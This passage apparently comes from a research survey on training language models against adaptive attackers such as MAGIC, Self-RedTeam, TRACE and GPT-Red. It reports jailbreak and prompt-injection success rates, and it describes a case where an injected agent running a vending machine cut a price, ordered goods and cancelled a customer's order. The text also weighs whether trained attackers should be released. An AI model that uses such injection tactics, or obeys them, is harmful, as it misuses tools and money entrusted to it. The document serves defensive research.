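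These gains don't show that the attacker has to keep learning. MAGIC tests this in ablations that change the attacker while training the same defender.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Fixed, trained attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
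| Attacker without preparatory training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Attacks succeed more often against full MAGIC than against the other three trained versions. Its advantage is that the defender still answers nearly all harmless requests. This may be because an attacker that keeps learning gets better at making harmless requests look suspicious, which gives the defender practice in telling them from harmful ones. On this evidence, a stronger attacker helped to keep the defender useful but didn't reduce harm.

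Self-RedTeam's comparison is more favourable to trained attackers. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-14B trained on fixed attack data, and 37.2% of the time against the same model trained through self-play. The success rates differed by two percentage points or less on HarmBench's adversarial prompts and on a collection of well-known jailbreaks.

Co-training can also stall if the attacker keeps using the same few tactics. Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed more varied than one trained against a fixed model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that co-training with GRPO still narrowed the attacks, and two recent remedies didn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest this narrowing may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. *CoER* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, trains each side against past opponents as well as the current one, which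 should at least stop the defender from forgetting old attacks.

### Single messages and conversations

Self-RedTeam's attacks are single messages. Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn framework, but in its main training algorithm the attacker rewrites each request once and the defender replies once. They extend MAGIC to conversations by changing the attacker's instructions, without extra fine-tuning on multi-turn examples.

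The protection carries over only partly to multi-turn conversations. Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, the multi-turn attacker from earlier sections, from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-parameter version. MAGIC lowered X-Teaming's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model from 94.9% to 85.4% when success with any of ten attack strategies counted. The share of individual attacks that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

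TRACE's defence, which learned from whole conversations, reduced the success rates of two other multi-turn attacks on the same model by 31 and 50 points. The attacks and judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model needs to train on conversations to resist multi-turn attacks. MTSA, described under the first view, also trained its target on conversations and made it much harder to attack. A useful next step would be to co-train a defender with a multi-turn attacker, then train a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender. A falling success rate during co-training can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker has stopped improving, and only a new attacker would distinguish the two.

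### GPT-Red

The largest known use of a trained attacker for defence is GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a much larger effort, which used about as much computing power as some of the company's biggest post-training runs.

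OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defender models, which were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing to work. Each scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a webpage, an email or a tool's output.

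GPT-Red also worked in scenarios it hadn't trained on. In a copy of an earlier red-teaming competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

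OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, it fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

This is the best evidence that a trained attacker can improve a model people use. But the 0.05% failure rate has the same limitation as TRACE's 9.43%, because GPT-Red had finished training before it produced the attacks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI gives no figure for a version of GPT-Red retrained against the hardened model, and it says scaling up self-play has continued to uncover new threats to existing models. Even at that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries if the tries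 were independent, though the real failures probably cluster in a few scenarios.

GPT-Red is conversational only in a limited sense. It revises its attack after observing the target's response, as a closed-loop attacker does, but the aim is to find an injection that works, often one hidden in material the agent reads, rather than to prepare the target over several turns. Its results therefore support training against adaptive attackers in general, but are weaker evidence about defending against attacks that develop over a conversation.

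### Whether to publish the attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't gain its abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes it as working too well to release. Keeping it internal also prevents outsiders from checking the published figures or trying the attacker on other companies' models.

Academic groups have mostly been more open. Wen and colleagues published MAGIC's code. In the TRACE paper, He and colleagues also link to their code, but say they will release materials only for controlled research and reproducing benchmarks, and will remove or restrict highly actionable attack details where appropriate. Self-RedTeam's code is also public, and its developers plan to make users acknowledge the risks and agree to legitimate uses before downloading the trained models. In their impact statement, they accept that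 people could use the attacks against less secure models, but argue that finding weaknesses first is necessary for building good defences.

Researchers have already used published models to check earlier results. Wen and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam's released Qwen models and confirmed that the 7-billion-parameter model was safer on most tests. But they found that the share of X-Teaming's individual attacks that worked fell only from 50.7% to 50.4%. Park and colleagues had to rebuild SEMA without its code, which makes it harder to judge whether their comparison was fair.

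However, outside testers don't always need a trained attacker to show that a model's safety can get worse between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used existing public attack methods and found that their success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next point release. Part of that rise may reflect the newer model's greater willingness to answer adversarial prompts in general.

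The argument against releasing a trained attacker is that others can reuse it with little effort. Most of the work is in training, and even TRACE's small attacker works well on commercial models it never trained against. Gated access helps only until somebody shares the files. Self-RedTeam's safeguards also include instructions for the model to refuse requests to write attacks, but anyone who runs the model themselves can delete them.

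Withholding the attacker's weights protects less when the code is public and training takes four hours. It protects much more in GPT-Red's case, because few groups could afford to repeat the training. The method's design also determines whether a developer can release the defender without the attacker. This is possible with MAGIC, which uses separate models, but not with Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both.
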